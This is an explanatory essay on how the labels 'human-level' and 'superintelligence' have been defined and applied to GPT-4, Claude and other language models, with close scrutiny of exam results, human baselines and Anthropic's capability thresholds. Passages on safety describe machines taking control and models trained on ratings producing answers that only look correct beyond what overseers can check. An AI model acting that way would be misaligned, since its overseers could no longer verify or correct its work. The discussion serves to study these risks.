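# What "human-level" and "superintelligence" mean when applied to GPT-4, Claude, GLM-4 and their successors

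## What "human-level" and "superintelligence" mean

"Human-level" and "superintelligence" are labels for comparing artificial intelligence (AI) with people. A human-level system performs about as well as people on some stated tasks. A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Between the two is the "superhuman" system, which beats the best people at a stated task or field that may be as narrow as chess.

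The terms "human-level" and "superintelligence" are older than the language models people now apply them to. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, writers have used these terms to compare it and other language models, including Anthropic's Claude and GLM-4 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with people. By 2026, some researchers, several companies and the US government were using the stronger term, "superintelligence", for systems of this kind.

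### Models, benchmarks and human ratings

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers tune those numbers on a large amount of text until the model is good at predicting what comes next. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To judge whether a benchmark score is human-level, researchers have to compare it with the scores of actual people, who are called the comparison group.

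A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human ratings, turned language models into usable chatbots.

The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. After many such comparisons, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the marks. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, which moves toward 0 or 1 as the gap widens. The engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

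The scores in that formula measure what raters prefer, not whether an answer is true. If raters regularly prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, training pushes the model towards the wrong answers. The method therefore assumes that people can judge the outputs, which is a safe assumption for a recipe or a short email but much less safe for a long mathematical proof or a large program. For those harder tasks, developers also use automatic checks where they can, such as tests that the code must pass.

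### The definitions of Good, Bostrom and OpenAI

The later definitions descend from one by the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would surpass people at it and could design a better machine, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

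Good thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century, but it didn't. He was closer to right in the paper's abstract, where he expected the first such machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". Language models are artificial neural networks, although he based his account of how the circuitry would work on a theory about assemblies of brain cells.

Three decades later, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind ranged from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but in his view they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have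 a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a similarly broad definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions leave open whether a superintelligence is conscious and whether it runs on a computer.

The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes them briefly.

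- A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster, by which Bostrom meant several orders of magnitude. At ten thousand times human speed it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips anything that exists now. It does best on work that people can split into parts.
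- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom's yardstick was the distance between people and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

Bostrom's speed form of superintelligence requires a system that can do *all* that a human intellect can do, but much faster. The term is easy to misapply to language models because they produce text far faster than people do, even if they have large gaps in ability.

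Bostrom illustrated collective superintelligence with an imagined planet, a million times as populous as Earth, on which 700,000 scientists of the rank of Newton or Einstein would be alive at once. In the discussion beneath the reading-group guide, one commenter disputed that more scientists mean more science. By that commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists rose. Another commenter, an experimental physicist who had worked on graphene, said this was because scientists had done the simple experiments first and each new one was harder. This is a forum argument based on one person's unpublished count, so it should not carry much weight. Still, on either account, adding minds brings less than proportionate results, which is a reason to doubt that a million copies of a competent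 model would amount to a collective superintelligence by number alone.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter instead defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the charter as new in April 2018. OpenAI's definition is about paid work and, unlike Good's and Bostrom's, requires that the system can act largely on its own.

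OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Whether that trigger has been met depends on what counts as AGI, so a vague definition leaves it unclear when the promise applies.

The company has not kept to one wording either. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a different test. A system might out-reason most people in conversation and still be unable to hold down a job unattended. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, the statement in which OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's aims, used "AGI", "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" within a few paragraphs and defined none of them. (By the account in heise online's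 *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles are no longer only about the future and increasingly about the present.)

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, counted 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI systems. It also cites research which found that AI researchers more often use definitions based on technical function, while policymakers more often use definitions that refer to human-like performance, as the label "human-level" does.

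The same review gives an example of the problems a badly chosen term can cause. In the 1990s, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary improvements in chips kept pushing computers past that threshold, so officials had to raise it six times within a decade.

### Four things that every label leaves open

Calling a system human-level or beyond has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, the comparison group, the margin, and the reliability required. The definitions above specify some of these but not others.

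| Definition | Tasks | Comparison group | Margin | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | all intellectual activities | any person, however clever | "far surpass" | not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | practically every field | the best human brains | "much smarter" | not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014 | virtually all domains | humans; later in the book, the best current minds | "greatly exceeds" | not stated |
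| OpenAI charter, 2018 | most economically valuable work | "humans", no further detail | any lead will do | not stated, though "highly autonomous" implies some |

Whether a model counts as "human-level" depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose that, on a test of 100 mathematics problems, the average adult solves 5, a mathematics graduate 40, the best living problem-solver 90, and all the world's mathematicians working together 100. A model that solves 60 is above human level compared with the average adult or the graduate, but below it compared with the best problem-solver or the whole profession.

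Bostrom's book defines two of these reference points. His "human baseline" is a representative adult in a developed country with access to the usual sources of information and technical aids, and he fixed it at 2014 so that it would not change over time. His "civilization baseline" is the combined ability of all humanity, and he called a system strongly superintelligent only if it was vastly above that level. A comparison between a model and people is hard to interpret if it doesn't specify which aids the people had, because a person with a search engine performs differently from one in an exam hall.

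How far a model exceeds human performance is a separate question from which humans it is compared with. If the model improves from 60 problems to 91, it beats the champion by one problem and is superhuman on this test, but nobody would say that it *greatly* exceeds human performance. Most fields, however, have no unit for measuring that margin.

None of the definitions in the table specifies whether a model must solve a problem every time or only once in several attempts. If the model that scored 60 tried each problem ten times, it might solve 60 problems at least once but only 30 every time. Someone who can easily check answers could discard the failures and benefit from all 60, while someone who has to act on a single unchecked answer could count on only 30.

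Test designers also have to choose the problems, and they tend to pick tasks that can be written down in a paragraph and marked against an answer key. General wisdom and social skills, which Bostrom listed in 1998, don't fit this format. Researchers have since proposed scoring scales for AGI that settle some of these choices in advance, and a public petition on superintelligence gives its own definition.

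### A chess engine, a pocket calculator and an imagined scientist

Chess is the clearest case because it has a unit of skill, the Elo rating, which is based on players' results. A rating lead of *d* points gives an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 400 points predicts about 0.91 of a point per game and a lead of 800 about 0.99. The best chess engines are so far above the world champion that a serious match would be pointless. They fully meet the criteria of comparison group, margin and reliability, because they beat the best individual by a wide, measurable margin almost every time. They fail on tasks, since a chess engine can't even take in a request to plan a train journey. Bostrom made this point using the chess program Deep Fritz.

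A pocket calculator is an even more lopsided case. It multiplies faster than any human prodigy and makes almost no mistakes as long as the answer fits on its display. Good noted in the 1960s that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination. If superhuman performance at one task were enough for superintelligence, pocket calculators would have qualified since the 1970s.

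Would a system count as a superintelligence if, in every science, it were better than the best living specialist at picking research questions, designing experiments, proving theorems and interpreting data? No person has ever been able to do this, so the system would exceed every individual.

Whether this system counts as a superintelligence still depends on details. If it is only slightly better than each specialist, it is superhuman across the sciences but does not "greatly" exceed human performance. If one in ten of its ideas is brilliant and the other nine are wrong in ways that take a laboratory a year to discover, its unreliability is a serious problem however good the tenth is. Even if it is dependable and far better than the specialists, that describes only its scientific work, and not its ability to negotiate a contract, judge a witness, calm a frightened patient or run a town. In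 such cases Bostrom named the domain, as in "engineering superintelligence", his term for an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in engineering. By the same convention, this system would be a scientific superintelligence, not simply a superintelligence.

Unlike the chess engine, the imagined scientist could work on its own successors and on systems for the fields in which it is weak, because the sciences include computer science. Bostrom argued that any of his three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, and Good's intelligence explosion starts from the same ability. A system that falls short of superintelligence can therefore still be a plausible route to it.

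Language models are hard to place on this line. They attempt nearly any task that people can put into words, which no chess engine does, but they can be far better than people at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. This unevenness is commonly called jaggedness. Bostrom expected it of early AI systems generally, and thought their strengths and weaknesses would look very different from those of people. Jaggedness makes "human-level" an awkward description, because a system whose average score is near the human one may be close to human on hardly any single task.

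### Why going beyond human level was thought to matter for safety

The worry about control is as old as the idea of superintelligence. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning from the mathematician Alan Turing that thinking machines would be humbling even if people could keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes another passage from that year in its timeline of early arguments. In it, Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

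Good was more hopeful. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The version on organism.earth ends before that condition, while Gizmodo includes it. The condition is a strange one to rely on, because people who need the machine's advice to control it also need a way to know that the advice is honest, and Good doesn't offer one.

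How long people would have to find one depends on the speed of the climb. Good's argument shows, at most, that each machine *could* design a better one. It does not show that each improvement comes as easily as the last. Bostrom put the missing premise as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Progress accelerates if the system supplies more and more of the design effort while recalcitrance stays level or falls, and it slows if recalcitrance rises faster than the effort. Bostrom admitted that this relationship is only qualitative, since its terms have no units. He still thought that a slow transition, over decades or centuries, was improbable, and that going from human level to far beyond it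 might be easier than reaching human level. On that view, the period in which people can deal with the system more or less as equals could last months or years, or perhaps much less.

When a model trained on human ratings is weaker than its raters, they see its mistakes and mark them down. When it is about as good as an expert, another expert can check its work, with roughly as much effort as doing the work again. Beyond that point, raters may no longer be able to tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, and training then rewards answers for looking correct. They would also be poorly placed to notice afterwards that something had gone wrong, so they might lose the ability to correct the model as well as to check its work.

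The three machines in the last example differ in how easily people can check their work. A grandmaster may not understand an engine's move, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won, and a lost game hurts nobody. A second calculator can check the first. The imagined scientist might propose a drug, or a change to a power grid, that no specialist can fully assess and whose bad effects appear years later. Checking work is often easier than doing it, but how much easier varies by task. Oversight can therefore fail long before any system counts as superintelligent, on tasks where the work is beyond the rater and no quick test exists.

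OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledged the problem and said that more powerful models would need new alignment techniques, along with tests to show when the current ones are failing. In the shorter term, OpenAI planned to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and in the longer term, to use AI to come up with better ideas for alignment. An AI that helps with evaluation can extend what a rater can check, for instance by pointing to a line in a long program that may contain a mistake. But the rater has to trust that AI, and someone has to have judged its outputs too.

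## GPT-4: exam scores and the claim of human-level performance

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* claimed "human-level performance" on various professional and academic benchmarks, but conceded in the same sentence that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations. The claim was narrower than the headlines that followed, because it covered a list of exams and compared GPT-4 with whoever had taken each one. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, but few later claims of human-level performance have received such close scrutiny.

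### The exams and how OpenAI ran them

OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on more than thirty tests, most of them as percentiles. A model at the 90th percentile scored higher than about 90% of the people who took the test. GPT-4's results ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | about 90th | about 10th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | about 88th | about 40th |
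| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | about 99th | about 63rd |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP Biology (advanced school exam) | 85th–100th | 62nd–85th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

Some ranges are wide because the exams have few grades. GPT-4 got the top grade in AP Biology, but so did 15% of the students, so the grade doesn't show where the model ranks within that 15%.

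The questions came from past papers or from practice exams that OpenAI bought. For multiple-choice sections, the company first showed the model some solved questions with explanations, then had it write an explanation and choose an answer. OpenAI had two versions of most of these exams, and it adjusted its procedure on one and ran the other once for the final score. The model had one try at each written answer, and one or two paid graders with relevant experience marked the essays. In the programming contests GPT-4 had ten attempts at each problem, yet in roughly half of OpenAI's simulated contests the models solved nothing.

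OpenAI found that a minority of the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data, so it also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two results. That was a sensible precaution, but nobody outside the company could repeat the check because OpenAI didn't release the training data.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 invented facts, made simple reasoning mistakes, accepted obviously false statements from users and did not learn from experience. One test question asked for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer named Elvis whose father was an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, whose father was not an actor. The correct answer was Perkins.

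GPT-4 could also be confidently wrong. Before post-training, its confidence closely matched its accuracy. About 80% of the answers to which it gave an 80% probability were right. Post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, weakened that match, so the released model's confidence was less useful for deciding which answers to check.

A person who passes a professional exam can usually do a good deal that the exam doesn't test. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against assuming the same of a machine with a similar score. She said standardized tests don't distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns and reasons flexibly. Even if every percentile in the table were right, it would measure only exam performance and wouldn't show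 whether GPT-4 could do the job.

### One bar exam score, four comparison groups

The bar exam result got the most attention. Law graduates in the United States generally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise, and many states use the Uniform Bar Exam. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half come from six essays and two longer practical tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. The most common pass mark is 270.

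OpenAI said that a score of 298 put GPT-4 in the top 10% of bar exam test takers, but it didn't say which test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of that figure. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no score distribution for it, though it did for other tests. The closest source he found was a footnote in a draft paper by the people who had run the test for OpenAI, at the legal software company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre. They mentioned a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration" but didn't say which one.

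The charts in circulation came from Illinois, which until 2019 published percentiles for its own, similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people take the bar exam in July, and many of those who take it in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so a score of 298 ranks much higher among February candidates than among July candidates.

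Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. Martínez had to estimate the percentile for first-time takers because nobody publishes their full distribution of scores. He assumed the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, twice the official first-timer average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. He worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and the share of first-timers who reached it. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of roughly 35 points, which puts GPT-4's score of 298 about 0.3 standard deviations above the average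 (10.4 / 35). About 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-timers score under 270 and fail, which leaves 69% who pass. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers, including the 31% who failed, so it beat another 31% who passed. Dividing 31 by 69 gives 45%. (The abstract of the paper has 48% here, but the results section and the table have 45%, which is what the arithmetic supports.)

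In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez favoured comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers, or with those who passed if the point is to compare it with an actual lawyer. That seems right for the way people used the 90% figure. He cites a Forbes headline, "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar", but most of the test takers in that comparison were not yet lawyers, and many had already failed once. The researchers who ran the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

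Martínez's correction weakens the "top 10%" claim more than the "human-level" claim. On the exam as a whole, GPT-4 scored at the 45th percentile of newly qualified lawyers, so it performed about as well as they did. It did worse on the written half, where it beat about 15% of them. Martínez thought that essays resemble legal work more closely than multiple-choice questions do. If he is right, the combined score overstates GPT-4's performance on the part of the exam most relevant to a lawyer's job.

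The essay score is also the less reliable of the two. Official graders use a detailed rubric for each question, train for the task, and first mark 30 practice essays to check that they agree. The lawyers on the team that tested GPT-4 instead compared its essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose original marks are unknown. At first the graders also knew which essays were the model's, although independent lawyers who later marked blinded samples gave them scores at least as high. Martínez calculated that if the true mark was nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test-takers to the 24th. The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer, because it scored 28 points above the usual passing mark.

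He reproduced the multiple-choice score, with GPT-4 answering 75.6% of the questions correctly over 50 runs, against 75.7% in the original test. Both figures came from prompts that told the model it was taking the bar exam and specified how to answer. Accuracy fell to 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and rose to 79.5% with the best settings and several worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Human candidates have no obvious equivalent of the prompt, so a model's percentile should be reported with the prompt that produced it.

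*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training smaller models for the same exam, adds two complaints about the original test. The testers presented only GPT-4's best performances, and outsiders can't verify their claim that the exam questions weren't in its training data. The score could therefore be too high, though neither complaint shows that it is.

GPT-4 still did much better than GPT-3.5. Martínez estimated that GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, compared with the 62nd for GPT-4. He called the improvement impressive, perhaps more so than the one OpenAI reported.

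### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Later that month, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by a Microsoft team with Sébastien Bubeck as lead author, called GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of an AGI system. Schreiner, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that the team took AGI to mean a system at the human level, so the paper extended "human-level" from exam results to intelligence in general.

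According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), the team had used the model for six months before the release while working to build it into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft therefore had a product that depended on GPT-4's reputation. Synced's *Microsoft Does a Deep Dive on GPT-4, Finds “Sparks of AGI”* (2023) lists mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology among the fields in which the researchers reported human-level performance.

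The researchers tested GPT-4 informally. Standard benchmarks might have been in its training data, so they made up new problems and judged many of the answers themselves. In the best-known test, they asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from typed commands. An experiment like this can show that a model is capable of something surprising, but it gives little evidence of how often the model succeeds, because the researchers chose which exchanges to print. There was also usually no group of people doing the same tasks for comparison.

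"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994. They described it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The definition is sensible, but it sets no threshold for these abilities and names no comparison group. GPT-4 clearly lacked one of the abilities, since OpenAI had acknowledged that the model did not learn from its experience.

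GPT-4 was also weak at planning. The researchers attributed this to the model producing its answer one piece at a time without being able to go back and revise, so it struggled when it needed to know the end before it could write the beginning. For example, to change one number in 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 so that the total becomes 99, the solver has to see that the total must rise by 27, which is 3 × 9, before writing that the 4 should be a 7. A model that starts to answer before working this out can easily commit itself to a wrong number.

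The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that "early yet incomplete" is so open to interpretation that a calculator might qualify, as quoted in lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college. His more serious objection, in Communications of the ACM, was that other scientists couldn't test the paper's central claim because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how the model worked or what data it was trained on. Without the training data, critics can't tell whether a clever answer was new or a close copy of something on the internet.

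Outsiders couldn't rerun the tests on the same model either, because Bubeck's team had used an early version without the restrictions that OpenAI added before release. How much the difference matters depends on the test. OpenAI found that post-training left average scores on multiple-choice exams about the same but made the model's confidence less reliable. A failure to reproduce a published answer could therefore mean that the original was a fluke or that OpenAI had since changed the model.

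### A cognitive age of 20

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic comparison in *CogLM*. They wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions about ten abilities, based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in four stages. The early abilities are simple, such as knowing that a ball still exists when a cloth covers it. The last stage includes deduction and planning.

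To link scores to ages, the researchers gave a shorter version to people between 6 and 20. They received 207 questionnaires and discarded those that had taken less than ten minutes, which left 141. They also corrected the scores for guessing. On a question with four options, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1/3, so someone who guesses averages zero. A formula fitted to most of the questionnaires then turned a person's average scores in the four stages into an age:

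age = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄ + b

Here S₁ to S₄ are the stage averages and b is a constant. The resulting weights w₁ to w₄ were in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. The formula gave GPT-4 an age of 20.0. The scores below are percentages after the correction for guessing.

| Ability | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects persist | 92.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Empathy | 85.5 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
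| Deduction | 27.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Judging how two statements relate | 49.0 | 61.0 | 82.0 |
| Planning | 6.7 | 59.4 | 95.6 |
| Resulting age | 16.1 | 20.0 | 21.5 |

GPT-4 matched adults on deduction and scored slightly higher on empathy, where empathy meant choosing the expected answer to questions such as which present to buy for a cousin who likes the outdoors. It scored 36 points lower than adults on planning, although people did not find those questions especially hard. A typical one involved putting a few activities in an order that obeyed rules about which must come before which.

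An age of 20 doesn't reflect that gap because planning is one of three abilities in the fourth stage, so it contributes only a third of one stage's average. The published scores and ages of the three groups imply that each point of planning adds about 0.02 years. GPT-4's age would have been about nine months higher if it had planned as well as the adults, and still between 18 and 19 if it had done no better on planning than guessing. GPT-3.5 barely beat guessing at planning and still received an age of 16.

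The age formula works reasonably well for people because their abilities tend to develop together. Someone who reasons like a 20-year-old can almost always put four activities in order, so you can roughly predict a person's abilities from a single number. Language models' abilities don't develop together in this way, and fitting the formula to children can't show that it works for models. A test like this also couldn't show that a model was superhuman, because a perfect score would give an age of only about 23, compared with 21.5 for adults.

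### Faults in the human side of the comparison

The human scores for the bar exam and CogLM at least came from many people. Researchers in language processing had often used much weaker baselines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers in natural language understanding (NLU) produced these baselines. It looks closely at SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks, on six of which the best systems beat the human score.

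On most of those tasks, the systems answered the full test, while people answered a small sample. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0 comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. With so few questions, chance could move the score by about six points either way. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4, so its lead over people could be due to chance.

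The people tested also had little reason to try hard. Crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading task where machines outscored people. Pay on other tasks was as high as $23.75 an hour, and for one task it was unknown. Some answer keys also contained errors. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. Errors like this penalize careful readers and may reward a system that has picked up accidental patterns in the data.

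Such patterns, and overlap between training and test questions, can account for a large part of a score. Declerck and colleagues cite a system that correctly answered 76% of the questions in one test, but below 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. They recommend that benchmark designers train human participants properly, pay them more, publish their number and backgrounds, and release the individual answers. They add that bad baselines give no real evidence that the systems were superhuman, but don't show that people were better either.

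By these standards the bar exam has an unusually good human baseline, since candidates prepare seriously and have a strong reason to pass. But Martínez points out that they have little reason to score much above the pass mark, so even here the upper percentiles may understate how well people could do if extra points mattered. He also notes that human candidates take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed a huge body of text. Whether that counts as cheating or studying is partly a matter of taste, but it means the same score tells us something different about GPT-4 than about a person.

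Researchers were still working on these faults in 2025 and 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, tells developers to state how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also report the uncertainty in the human score, the resources people could use, and any important differences between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why. The subject is still a small part of the literature on testing AI. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) sorted 730 items from papers on evaluation by theme, and only 37 were mainly about human evaluation or baselines.

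## Claude: from "near-human" to named capability thresholds

Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, a year after GPT-4. It said the largest, Claude 3 Opus, had "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude 3 model series with ‘near-human’ capabilities in some areas* (2024). OpenAI had listed the exams behind its own claim, but Anthropic's phrase doesn't specify which complex tasks it covers or which people the model was compared with.

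Anthropic's published evidence for the "near-human" claim was a chart comparing Claude 3 with OpenAI's and Google's models on benchmarks of reasoning, expert knowledge, mathematics and other skills. The chart included no human scores. It supported the claim that Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4 on those tests, but the "near-human" claim also requires knowing how GPT-4 compared with people, and even GPT-4's rank on the bar exam depended heavily on the comparison group. A news article on the launch, *The AI wars heat up with Claude 3*, called the claim heady and noted that companies can easily cherry-pick benchmarks.

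The phrase "near-human" was reasonable for fluency alone, and perhaps even modest, because language models already wrote smoother English than many people do. Comprehension is much harder to establish, and a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of it.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "AGI" an imprecise term loaded with hype and said he preferred "powerful AI". He defined this as, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. No person is that good at so many subjects, so Amodei's "powerful AI" is well beyond human-level in the usual sense. It is close to Bostrom's superintelligence in breadth, but doesn't have to surpass humans by as wide a margin.

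### The thresholds for weapons and AI research

Anthropic now asks narrower questions in its system cards, the long documents it publishes with each model. These questions come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks built around capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a specific ability that a developer has said in advance will trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, defines the thresholds in full. Three weeks later the company applied them to Claude Opus 5.5 and published the results in that model's *System Card* (2026).

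| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Does Claude Opus 5.5 cross it, in Anthropic's judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: known chemical and biological weapons | significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | yes, as a precaution |
| CB-2: new chemical and biological weapons | stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | no |
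| Automated research | fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in AI or another sensitive field | no |

CB-1 concerns what someone with a science degree could do with the model's help, not how the model compares with a person. A model could therefore cross it while knowing less than every expert in the field. CB-2 compares the model with the best specialists in the world. For AI research, the comparison group is Anthropic's scientists and engineers, particularly the senior ones.

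Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model has crossed CB-1. It treats its leading models as if they had, and gives them automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges. On a test of virology questions that include images, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic counts this result only as a "notable" capability, one of several signs that the model may have crossed the lower threshold, whereas OpenAI could have made a headline of a similar result in 2023. Answering questions about viruses is a small part of what a weapons programme would have to do.

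For CB-2, the company relied more on people working with the model. Specialists in biological and chemical defence developed scenarios with it and rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. The panel was small and its members disagreed widely, so the ratings are better evidence that the model falls short of a 4 than of its exact level.

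Another exercise came closer to testing substitution. The outside firm Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the firm that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

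That might look like a model replacing scarce experts, but the specialists in this exercise had doctorates and weren't necessarily among the few best in the world. Every team also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far behind the generalists would have been without it. (Seven of the nine participants who were asked thought the task would have been impossible.)

Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 in this area. On its Transparency Hub, which summarizes the cards, Anthropic (2026) reports that the newer model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts. It also made errors that users without expertise in the subject missed. This last weakness matters most for the threshold, because a team that needs a world-class specialist to catch the model's mistakes hasn't replaced the specialist.

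### Whether Claude can replace Anthropic's researchers

Anthropic uses two signs to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold for AI research. One is a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI. The other is a model that could nearly replace its research staff. Anthropic reports neither for Opus 5.5. The model scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic employees had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would reach 85%.

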